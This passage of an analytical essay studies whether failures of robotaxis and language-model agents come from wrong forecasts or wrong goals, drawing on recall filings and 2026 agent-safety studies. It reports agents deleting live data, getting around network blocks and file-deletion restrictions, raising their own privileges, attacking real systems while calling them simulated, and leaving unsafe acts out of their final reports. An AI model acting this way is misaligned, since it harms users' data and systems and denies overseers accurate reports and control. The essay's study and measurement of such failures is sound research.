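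In March 2023, a car from Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise explained the crash in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The car had detected both halves of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but then the rear half blocked the car's view of the front half. The software predicted the rear half's motion as if the hidden front half were still moving forward and pulling it along. The bus was actually slowing down, and the car braked too late.

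Cruise called this an inaccurate prediction, but it started with a wrong estimate of what the front of the bus was doing at that moment, so it is both a state error and an error about others. A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault, and Cruise updated all 300 affected cars within two days of the collision.

Cruise's earlier recall, in 2022, is harder to judge. One of its cars was turning left at a junction in San Francisco while another car approached at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car predicted that the other driver would turn right, into its path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other driver instead left the lane, went straight and hit the rear of the Cruise car.

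In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise wrote that this was the only such incident in over 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. That is a better figure than any available for agents that delete data, because it includes the turns on which nothing went wrong. But a single event leaves the true rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. The figure also does not measure the predictor's accuracy, since very few of those turns would have involved a speeding car in the wrong lane.

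The forecast was wrong, but it may have been reasonable, because most drivers in a right-turn lane turn right. If the software accurately estimated a 5% chance that the other car would go straight, the crash was partly bad luck. If it estimated no chance, it was overconfident. Cruise did not publish the probability, but it reported that its updated software, with improved prediction, would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. By the company's analysis, then, a better forecast was possible.

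### Wrong beliefs about the present

Cruise's best-known accident involved a state error. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but still made contact. The car's software then had to choose between staying in place and pulling over out of traffic. It misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

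According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on features of the collision, such as where the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. The recall covered 950 vehicles and updated the software that detects collisions. Cruise wrote that with the update, the car would have stayed still. The car had misunderstood what had already happened, so better forecasts of other road users would not have helped.

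Cruise also estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles (James, 2023, *Cruise updates 950 robotaxis with new collision detection software*). Even with its own driving data and simulations, Cruise could narrow the rate only to within a factor of ten.

A robotaxi from another company, Zoox, made a related error in May 2025. The rider of an electric scooter hit the stopped car and fell to the ground beside it. The car then began to move, but did not touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explained that a car stopped or moving at less than half a metre per second could lose track of a person lying right next to it. The recall covered 270 vehicles. Once a car has lost track of a person, its collision predictions leave that person out, even if they are correct for everyone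 it still tracks.

In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles after observing 62 needless lane-line crossings near junctions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes the crossings to the cars mislabelling double-parked vehicles, receiving unexpected changes of route, and badly executing attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The mislabelling is a state error. The other causes seem to be planning faults, and Zoox mentions no wrong forecast.

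### The recalls of 2026

Waymo issued several recalls in 2026, and the filings from May and July do not cite wrong predictions as a cause. The May recall covered 3,791 vehicles and came after an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives no cause. If the car's software predicted that it would get through, it made an effect error, which would be the only clear one in these cases. If the software identified the danger but gave it too little weight, the fault was in its priorities. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood, which would help in either case, so it does not indicate the cause.

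The July recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, after failing to recognise ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, had put avoiding other hazards ahead of avoiding the zone, or both. The update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone.

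The problem continued, and in November Waymo announced two more recalls, one for entering closed motorway lanes and one for mishandling manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. One car had also tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. It may have classified the police cars as ordinary slow traffic, or recognised the roadblock and still tried to pass. California banned Waymo from its motorways, and the company then stopped driving on motorways nationwide.

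The table sorts the cases whose filings or investigation reports describe what the car did.

| Case | Vehicles covered | What went wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | No recall | Software reclassified her and stopped using her earlier positions | State error leading to an error about others, then a late response |
| Cruise, left turn, 2022 | 80 | Expected an oncoming car to turn right | Error about others |
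| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | 300 | Assumed the hidden front half was still moving | State error and error about others |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian, 2023 | 950 | Took the impact for a side collision | State error |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | 444 | Predicted the wrong motion | Error about others |
| Zoox, fallen scooter rider, 2025 | 270 | Could lose track of a person beside the car | State error |
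| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | Concluded that it was blocking a priority vehicle | Probably an error about others, combined with a wrong priority |
| Zoox, lane crossings, 2025 | 332 | Mislabelled parked vehicles and manoeuvred badly | State error and planning faults |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for water but drove on | Effect error or wrong priority |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | 3,871 | Missed the zone or ranked other hazards above it | State error, wrong priority or both |

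### What makers' filings can establish

For every case except Tempe, this classification relies on what the companies wrote about their own products. Their filings are good evidence for dates, software versions, the number of cars and what the cars visibly did. An admission that the software made a wrong prediction is also somewhat credible, since a company has little reason to invent a defect.

The companies have reasons to choose favourable words. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the fuller text of its filing, Cruise wrote that the other car's position "reasonably indicated" a right turn and that its own car chose the less dangerous of two risks. It quoted a police report that put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise said it filed the report because NHTSA had suggested it, and the representative named on the form was a communications manager. NHTSA wrote more bluntly, in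 a summary quoted by Claims Journal, that the software might "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little to a sudden change.

Of the nine recall reports described here, only the two from Zoox fill in the field for the cause. The other seven leave it empty or mark it as not reported. When Waymo first reported the towed-truck defect, NHTSA replied with a letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), that required an amended form. The letter asked for details of the faulty component and how Waymo had identified the affected vehicles, but not for the cause. Two days later, Waymo supplied this information in an amended form but still gave no cause in the cause field.

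Companies usually reveal more in their descriptions of the defect and the remedy. Waymo described the school-bus fault mainly as a prediction error, and only the remedy shows that the order of the rules was also wrong. But a remedy is indirect evidence of the cause, because engineers may choose the quickest safe change instead of correcting the original error.

None of the nine reports includes the logs, so a reader can't check which paths the software considered, what probability it gave each one, or how the planner used them. NTSB obtained that kind of data from Uber for the Tempe crash. The data show that the software kept discarding information it needed to predict the pedestrian's path, then waited a second after it got the prediction right. A one-sentence filing might have described the crash only as a failure to predict that path.

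### Measuring the share due to prediction

Companies blamed prediction at least in part in four of the nine recall reports. Like the reports of deleted data, these are selected cases and do not show how often prediction causes failures, since companies report only defects they have found and judged serious enough. The number of vehicles recalled does not show this either, because it counts the cars that ran the software and so reflects the size of the fleet. For example, Waymo's school-bus recall covered about seven times as many vehicles as its towed-truck recall.

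A proper estimate of how often wrong predictions cause failures would start from a random sample of failures and their logs. Engineers could replay each failure in a simulator, replacing the predicted paths of other road users with their actual paths and leaving perception and planning unchanged. If the simulated car then drives safely, prediction was a cause of the failure. Cruise made a similar comparison when it tested whether its updated software would have avoided the left-turn collision. The method becomes less reliable once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, because other road users might then have acted differently.

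Even a perfect study of this kind could not assign every failure to a single cause. Suppose that of ten failures, three result from a wrong forecast alone, three from a wrong priority alone, and four only from both together. Perfect forecasts would prevent seven of the ten, and perfect priorities would also prevent seven. These shares add up to 140% because fixing either fault would prevent the four mixed cases. "70% of failures come from prediction" and "70% of failures come from planning" could therefore both be true. The school-bus violations may belong to this mixed group.

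### Forecasting scores and safe driving

Developers usually compare prediction software on recorded traffic. The software receives the first few seconds of a recording and predicts where each road user will be over the next few. A common score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted position $\hat{x}_t$ and the true position $x_t$ over $T$ moments:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert$$

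A predictor with a lower average error does not necessarily make a car safer. Suppose one predictor is off by half a metre in each of 1,000 forecasts. Another is off by 30 centimetres in 999 forecasts and by five metres in the remaining one, where it predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb but the pedestrian steps into the road. The second predictor has the lower average error, about 0.30 metres against 0.50, but its five-metre error could lead the car to hit the pedestrian.

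The direction of an error also matters. A forecast that places a cyclist one metre too far along a lane gets the same score as one that places the cyclist one metre too far to the side, but only the sideways error is likely to hide that the cyclist is moving into the car's path.

Many tests also let the software predict several paths for each road user and score only the one closest to the path actually taken. In Cruise's left turn, a predictor that gave both "turns right" and "goes straight" would have scored well, since one of them was correct. The planner would still have had to weight the two paths, and it could still have braked in the middle of the junction.

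Recorded traffic also does not react to the car being tested, so if the car brakes for a predicted danger, a recording made without that braking cannot show how the drivers around it would respond. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from the interaction between a new prediction method and the planner's old rule about priority vehicles. The filing gives no forecasting scores, so the new method may have been more accurate on average than the one it replaced. A test of the predictor alone could still have missed the fault, because the violation also depended on the planner's rule. Engineers would have to run the complete system in scenes with stopped school buses to find the fault.

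Risk recall is a more relevant measure than average distance because it is the share of real conflicts that the software predicted in time. In Tempe, the software predicted the conflict 1.2 seconds before impact, which counts as a success only if the car needed no more warning than that. Risk recall is hard to measure because conflicts are rare. If a situation like Cruise's left turn arises once in 123,560 turns, a company would need about 12 million turns to record 100 examples.

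## Studies that sort agents' harmful acts into mistakes and intentions

Several studies from 2026 examined hundreds of harmful acts by language-model agents, which researchers had provoked or collected from users' posts, and used a second model to grade them. The studies used different criteria to separate mistakes from intentional harm.

### Harm from ordinary requests

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for harm that computer-use agents cause without an attacker. These agents operate a desktop through screenshots, clicks and commands. Their system, AutoElicit, takes a harmless task from a standard benchmark and has a language model reword the instruction so that a careless agent might do damage. Other models check that a real user might write the new wording and that it can be interpreted safely. The agent then carries out the task,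 and an evaluator model scores the result. If no harm occurred, AutoElicit rewords the instruction and tries again, up to ten times.

In operating-system tasks, this search found harmful behavior by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 72.5% of 109 starting points. The rate was 81.6% for OpenAI's Operator and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was tested on a smaller sample. These rates measure how often a persistent search succeeds, not how often the agents fail in ordinary use. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs.

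Jones and colleagues wanted to count deliberate action towards a harmful result and exclude what they call general mistakes, in which an agent understands what the user wants but makes an error carrying it out, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". They expect such mistakes to disappear as agents become more capable. To identify deliberate action, they looked at the reasoning an agent writes as it works. Operator writes no such reasoning, so nobody could apply this test to its runs.

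Three researchers reviewed 166 runs by the two Claude models that the evaluator had counted as harmful, to check its judgments. They asked in turn whether the action had happened, whether it was harmful, whether the instruction was innocent, and whether the agent had planned the harmful act. They rejected 34 runs by majority vote. At least one reviewer cited a general mistake in about four of those, or 2.4% of the 166, which suggests that hardly any of the harm was accidental.

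That result depends heavily on how the reviewers understood the last question. Under their guidelines, they had to answer yes if any of the agent's reasoning suggested deliberate action towards the harmful behaviour. The furniture shop's agent mistook the live folder for a copy and planned to delete it. Its reasoning shows a plan for the harmful behaviour if that means deleting the folder, but not if it means losing the orders. Reviewers also had to mark harm that came from a mistake in pursuit of a harmless goal, which describes the same agent. They could therefore classify harm by a well-intentioned agent with a false belief as either intentional or a mistake.

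The reviewers were unanimous on the planning question 99% of the time, but nearly every answer was yes, so they would have agreed about that often even without reading closely. On the overall verdict, they were unanimous for 70.5% of runs, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.453. They found it harder to agree on whether an act was harmful and whether the instruction had invited it. The evaluator also sometimes greatly overcounted harm. In one set of 30 especially severe starting points, it found harm by Opus 4.5 in 93.3% of them, and the human reviewers confirmed it in 56.7%.

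### A login setting with three explanations

Jones and colleagues illustrate their boundary with a task involving SSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely. A user asked for a new account with restricted access. The user wanted a change for that account only, but the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine, which gave attackers a weaker way into every account. The researchers call this a goal alignment failure because the agent changed the global setting on purpose. But they also write that the agent had misinterpreted the change as a requirement of the task.

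An agent that misinterprets a request may not have a wrong goal. For example, an agent setting up a new account might change a global setting so that every account accepts passwords. If it knew the change would affect every account and thought the user wanted that, it misread the instruction. If it expected the change to affect only the new account, it made an effect error. If it knew the user would object and made the change anyway because that was easier, it had a misaligned goal. Its log would show a deliberate edit to the global setting in all three cases.

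Rerunning the agent could help separate mispredictions from misreadings. The engineers could tell one copy of the agent that the setting affects every account, and tell another that the user wants no other account changed. If only the first message stops the agent, the cause was probably a misprediction, and if only the second does, it was probably a misreading. If neither does, the agent has a different problem. Jones and colleagues group misreadings with misaligned goals, because they exclude only errors in carrying out a correctly understood request.

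In another of their cases, a user asked an agent to clean up untracked files, which are files that Git has not yet saved a version of, and then upload the project. The project had no saved history, so every file in it was untracked. The agent noticed this, but deleted them all and uploaded an empty update. Because it knew that every file was untracked, it probably didn't make a state error about the files. It may have followed the wording too literally, or failed to infer that deleting the untracked files would leave nothing to upload.

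Jones and colleagues argue that a lack of skill does not fully explain such failures, and they found them in newer models too. When they repeated the search on Claude Opus 4.6 from severe starting points, the evaluator counted harm in 80% of operating-system cases and 70% of cases involving several applications. This is some evidence that more capable models still cause harm under ambiguous instructions. But AutoElicit adapts its wording to each agent, so the result does not show that Opus 4.6 fails on the same instructions as weaker models.

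### What a stated belief is worth

In 2025, Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment, set in a fictional company. In the lethal scenario, an agent can cancel an emergency alert and leave a trapped person to die. An agent that misread the dispatch codes could cancel the alert while meaning to send help. It would send the same message as an agent that meant to let the person die, so a grader has to infer the intention from the agent's reasoning.

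How a study reports its results can hide this difference. *From 8B to Frontier*, an independent rerun of these tests, ran each condition 100 times and had GPT-4o grade the responses. It reports one verdict per run, on whether the model performed the harmful action, and notes that a second scorer sometimes gave different values. Suppose 30 of 100 agents cancel the alert and six of them misread a code. A grader that looks only at the action reports 30%, and one that correctly excludes misreadings reports 24%. A reader would need both numbers to work out how many agents made the mistake.

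In a later study, Anthropic described agentic misalignment as a model pursuing "its own motivation against a user's instructions". This definition excludes a misread code, but applying it requires evidence of a motive, which for a language model is often its written reasoning.

Training can make that reasoning misleading. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small OpenAI model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Afterwards, the reasoning before 92% of its harmful answers included an argument that its rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". Such arguments appeared before 34% of the harmful answers from the original model when it was given the same rewards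 without the constitution.

The rewards made harmful answers more likely without teaching the model anything new about shivs. The model that had learned a rule against such answers also produced arguments that the rule did not apply. Similar training might lead an agent to write "this folder is only a copy" whenever deleting the folder would earn a reward. The experiment concerned what a rule covers, not what an action causes, so it supports this possibility only by analogy.

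Khursheed and colleagues also point to a Claude model that kept attacking real computer systems while arguing that they were simulated. The model made a state error if it believed this and would otherwise have stopped, but the argument was an excuse if it would have carried on anyway. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned and also found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence and in some cases tried to stop the task. This openness is consistent with an honest mistake but is weak evidence of one, as it was for the agents that reported deleting data.

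### Posts that count as errors unless shown otherwise

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They searched for signs of it in conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. Their search terms matched 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. The researchers instructed it to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors.

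Posts counted if they scored at least 5, which required clear evidence and an explanation related to scheming that was more plausible than a mundane one. There were 895 such posts, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents. That is about half of 1% of the posts that passed the first screening. The other posts included jokes, advertisements, complaints about political bias and claims without evidence as well as honest mistakes, so the study gives no ratio of mistakes to intentions.

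The 698 incidents are not all intentional either. The study's definition of "scheming-related" covers any action that departs from what the user or developer wanted, even if the agent hides nothing, and the instructions to Claude list deleting valuable data as an example. In one incident, a script removed about ten times as many bookmarks as intended. In another, Claude deleted a user's Downloads folder through links it had not checked, much as the September agent emptied a live project through junctions. Both look like mispredictions. Telling the grader to assume error in doubtful cases could not exclude them, because the definition covers accidental deletions.

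Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more serious losses, including several deleted databases, might be better explained by limited capabilities, such as a failure to predict an action's consequences. Other incidents give stronger evidence that the agent knew it was violating a restriction. One agent recognised that it was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them, though a better prediction of the consequences might still have stopped it.

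To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' combined rating was 0.77. The researchers had chosen it as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, so its agreement on new posts may be lower. Weighted kappa also gives little weight to a difference between 4 and 5, although a post needs at least a 5 to count as an incident. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold one point higher would have left only 182.

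### Agents that press on after an error

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, recorded what agents did when something went wrong, without addressing intention. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and simulated one of seven everyday obstacles, including a missing file, a refused permission and a web page that no longer exists. In 1,297 of 2,000 such runs (about 65%), the agent did at least one thing that the grader rated as a medium or serious risk, such as searching unrelated folders, raising its own privileges or emailing strangers. In 406 successful runs without an obstacle, the grader found one medium-risk act and no serious ones.

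Agreement was much higher here than in the other two studies. Experts and the grading model chose the same category for 96.5% of 260 acts and the same severity for 89.2%. A second model graded 150 runs and agreed with the first on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour in 82% of them. The categories mostly describe visible acts, such as contacting a third party, which a grader can recognise without deciding what the agent expected or wanted.

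The drawback is that a single total combines very different causes. In one run, the agent made a state error. Its request for a data file failed, and it then received an ordinary web page from a search address. It mistook the page for the missing data, although the first line identified it as a web page, then analysed it and reported meaningless findings as a success. In another run, an agent found that the network blocked a site, worked out how the block operated and at first stopped. A setting meant to keep it working until it reached its goal then restarted it, and it went around the block. It already understood the restriction, so a better forecast of what the block did would not have changed its choice.

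During a trial for the study, an agent that could not find a text file on a researcher's website collected every text file from that person's public code instead. One file was a safety benchmark containing requests for help with making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems blocked the account, and the matter reached university administrators and campus security. The agent's search went far beyond its task, but it probably did not foresee these consequences. Even an agent that knowingly ignores a limit can be wrong about what will happen as a result.

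Jha and colleagues found that agents' final reports left out 41% of the medium and serious acts the agents had completed. These omissions make oversight harder, but they don't show that an agent was hiding something, since it may not have considered the act worth mentioning. More reasoning effort did not reduce the unsafe behaviour, which suggests that a lack of deliberation was not the main cause.

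Shayegani and colleagues study a similar tendency, which they call "blind goal-directedness", using hand-built scenarios in which the surroundings give an agent reason to stop. Counting the agents that continue does not show whether they misunderstood the warning or gave it too little weight. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the AI evaluation organisation METR, grades incidents by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, without separating these two causes. The grades help people decide how closely to watch agents, but engineers cannot use them to decide whether to correct an agent's beliefs or its priorities.

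### Errors that recur and errors that vary

Hägele and colleagues needed no judgement about any single act, because they compared many attempts at the same task. The idea came from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that an AI system could be misaligned either by narrowly pursuing a wrong goal or by pursuing no consistent goal at all, as people often do. Sohl-Dickstein called the second condition a "hot mess". To measure it, the researchers used a standard result from statistics:

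$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the gap between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much single results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Over a set of questions $q_i$, it is

$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

For example, suppose a run in the furniture shop scores 1 if the agent deletes the live folder and 0, the right result, if it does not. If the agent deletes the folder with probability $p$, its average result is $p$, so the squared bias is $p^2$. The variance is $p(1-p)$, and the two add up to a total error of $p$. Incoherence is therefore $1-p$. An agent that deletes the folder in 19 of 20 runs has an incoherence of 5%, and one that deletes it in 1 of 20 has an incoherence of 95%.

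For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues used a squared error of this kind, based on which software tests a model's code passed. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version built on probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CE}(y,f)] = D_{\text{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar{f}) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar{f} \,\|\, f)\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ contains the probabilities the model assigns to the options in one run, and $\bar{f}$ is a kind of average over runs. The left side is the expected error. The first term on the right measures how far the average is from the correct answer, and the second measures how far single runs are from the average.

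The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about risky AI behaviour. The researchers normally took at least 30 samples per question. On all of these tasks, incoherence was higher when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

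Longer reasoning might go with more incoherence because harder questions need longer reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by average reasoning length, is not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues tried to hold difficulty fixed by splitting the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still much more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar. This removes differences between questions but does not show that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model might reason for longer in the runs where it has already become confused.

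Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging the answers from several runs cut the variance in proportion to the number of runs, but an agent usually can't do this with actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder.

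### Where a wrong forecast falls

In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures on harder tasks become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". They expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. This inference treats bias as a sign of a wrong goal, but an agent that keeps making the same wrong prediction is also biased. If a misleading folder name leads the shop's agent to delete the folder in 19 of 20 runs, its incoherence is 5%, the same as for an agent that deletes the folder equally often because it values disk space above the orders.

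The same holds for the multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in all 30 samples has a large bias, and the obvious explanation is that it misunderstands the chemistry. Variance is equally unreliable as evidence that an agent meant no harm, as the furniture shop example in the table shows.

| Cause | Error in most runs, mainly bias | Error in few runs, mainly variance |
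|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | The folder's name misleads the agent every time | The agent usually opens the folder first but sometimes skips the check |
| Wrong goal | The agent always values disk space above the orders | The agent deletes the live folder only when it concludes that nobody will read the log |

AutoElicit's results give a real example of bias without an obvious wrong goal. Jones and colleagues took 152 instructions that had already caused harm once and reran each five times on Claude Haiku 4.5. Harm occurred in 57.6% of the runs. If each run scores 1 for harm and 0 for none, the incoherence can be at most $1 - 0.576$, or about 42%, so most of the error is bias. The researchers trace these failures to ambiguous wording that the agent read in an unsafe way. The estimate treats all harms as the same result and covers only these instructions.

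Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into two gaps. The first is between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the second is between that objective and what its designers intended. They warn that the second gap could come to dominate if designers specify objectives badly. Neither gap isolates wrong predictions, because a model that was trained on the right objective but consistently mispredicts the effects of one command would add to the first gap, as would a model that had learned a different goal.

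On the discussion site LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how much the model errs. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent although it hardly errs, and a rock is perfectly coherent. The post also objects that the paper largely assumes that models don't deceive their testers. In a reply, a commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Another post, *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, accepts the measurements but argues that incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

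The measurements are still useful for checking whether a single run is typical. Researchers could also repeat them after correcting the agent's belief, to help distinguish the effects of its forecasts from those of its goals. If the shop's agent then deleted the live folder in one of 20 runs instead of 19, most of the bias would have come from the false belief.

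## Whether better prediction is enough, and rules that need less of it

If a false belief leads the shop's agent to delete live orders, a better-informed agent should delete them less often. AI systems are improving quickly, so this kind of failure might become rarer without special work on safety.

### The case that the failure will fade

Since 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has distinguished between an AI system that tries to do what people want and one that succeeds. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system "intent aligned" if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". By this definition, an assistant that overlooks a harmful side effect is still aligned, and teaching it more about the world would improve its work without making it more aligned. Christiano at first described many problems outside this definition as less urgent, then withdrew the remark because he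 thought a definition should not settle research priorities.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests followed that score. On many safety tests, the results followed it closely. Ren and colleagues concluded that larger models will probably solve the problems covered by those tests anyway, and that safety researchers should favour problems that will persist. They also write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but they assume this rather than measure it.

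The history of bridge building offers some evidence that better prediction reduces failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

One of Ren and colleagues' results is evidence to the contrary. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that events it assigns a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. On exam questions, the chat models' calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with their accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but it also improves when a model is right more often, so it mostly measures accuracy.

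Calibration matters for outcome rules because an agent has to decide whether a risk is small enough to take. Suppose one model classifies 70% of folders correctly and has 70% confidence in each answer. Another classifies 95% correctly and always has 99.9% confidence. If the shop allows deletion only when the chance of a mistake is below 1%, the less accurate model never deletes anything. The more accurate one deletes every folder it classifies as a copy, and it is wrong 50 times as often as its confidence implies. The study shows that accuracy can improve a lot while calibration barely changes. It doesn't show how well today's agents are calibrated, because its models are now old and exam questions are not forecasts about commands.

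### What grows along with accuracy

People give better agents longer tasks. If each command has an independent chance $p$ of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in a task grows with the number of commands $n$. With $p$ at one in 10,000 and 100 commands, that chance is about 1%. If a new model halves $p$ but takes on tasks four times as long, the chance per task rises to about 2%. Splitting the same work into shorter tasks would not by itself lower the total risk, but longer tasks give people fewer occasions to check the work before the next command runs.

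Tasks have become longer. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document published in 2026 by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take people 2 to 17 weeks. It is less clear whether violations per task are rising or falling, because that depends on whether $p$ falls faster than $n$ grows. None of the studies described so far tracked $p$ across several generations of agents doing the same work.

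Agents' work may also become less familiar. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change after training. Experiments confirm that unfamiliar conditions cause errors, as when Cao and Bansal's simulated car reached a slippery surface. But these experiments don't show that agents' work is becoming less familiar overall. Training data also grow, and a tool that was new to one model may be well covered in the next model's training data.

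Rare harms are hard to learn about however capable the agent is. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. A million miles without needing help is therefore weaker evidence than Dalrymple and colleagues suggest when they write that such a car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, and the conclusion no longer holds if other drivers start to behave differently. A language model can partly make up for its lack of direct experience by reading about disasters, but the video models that Lai and colleagues tested on real incident reports often left out the severe outcomes.

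A better planner may also find more plans that look good only because its model is wrong. In Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment, choosing from more plans helped an agent only when its model included every player's orders. Those tests widened the search but kept the same predictor. A new generation of agents usually improves both, so the net effect could go either way.

The evidence therefore supports the claims about longer tasks and scarce data on rare harms. It confirms that unfamiliar conditions and wider searches can cause violations, but it doesn't show that either will outpace improvements in forecasting. A forecast also won't help an agent that ignores it. Zhao and colleagues' agents kept breaking rules even after seeing real results in a sandbox, and *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) addresses the same gap between knowing and acting.

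### Mistakes that could become catastrophes

A falling average rate of mistakes is little reassurance if a single mistake can cause severe damage. Suppose a power company asks an agent to fix a security flaw in the software at its 1,000 substations. The agent predicts that an update will be harmless and installs it everywhere within an hour. That winter, at peak demand, the update makes every substation disconnect and damages equipment that takes a year to replace.

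This invented case combines three features that make a wrong forecast worse. The damage is irreversible, so the agent can't correct itself after seeing the result. The situation has no precedent, so neither the agent nor its developers have data on it. And every substation depends on the same forecast. If 1,000 different agents each had an independent 1% chance of this mistake, about ten substations would fail, and the chance of even 50 failing would be negligible. If copies of one agent share the error, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but a nationwide blackout is a realistic risk only when the error is shared.

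Shared errors have already happened on a small scale. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes, and seven drove into a closed lane on a single day. Waymo could update its software after those incidents, but a later update doesn't help when the first failure does irreparable damage.

Good intentions might also make such a disaster harder to catch. The substation agent believes the update is safe, so it would pass a test for deception, its written reasoning would be sincere, and it would tell any engineer who asked that the update was safe. A monitor that looks for bad motives would find none, and the company might have stopped checking the agent's work because of its good record. Christiano has pointed out that a well-meaning AI system could also cause a disaster by building a misaligned system while trying to build an aligned one.

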